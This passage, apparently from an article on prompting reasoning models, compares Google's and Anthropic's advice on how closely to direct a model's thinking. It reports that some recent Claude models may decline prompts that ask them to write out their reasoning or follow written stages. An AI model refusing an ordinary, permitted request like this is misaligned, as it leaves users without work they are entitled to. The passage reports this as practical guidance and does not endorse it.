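The developers also differ on how closely to direct the model's thinking. Google recommends starting with general instructions and adding explicit steps if the first attempt falls short. Anthropic says that "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a plan written by a person. It also warns that several recent Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, might decline a prompt that asks them to write out their reasoning. It advises relying on their built-in thinking instead. These models might therefore decline a prompt with written stages, like Wang and Zhao's.
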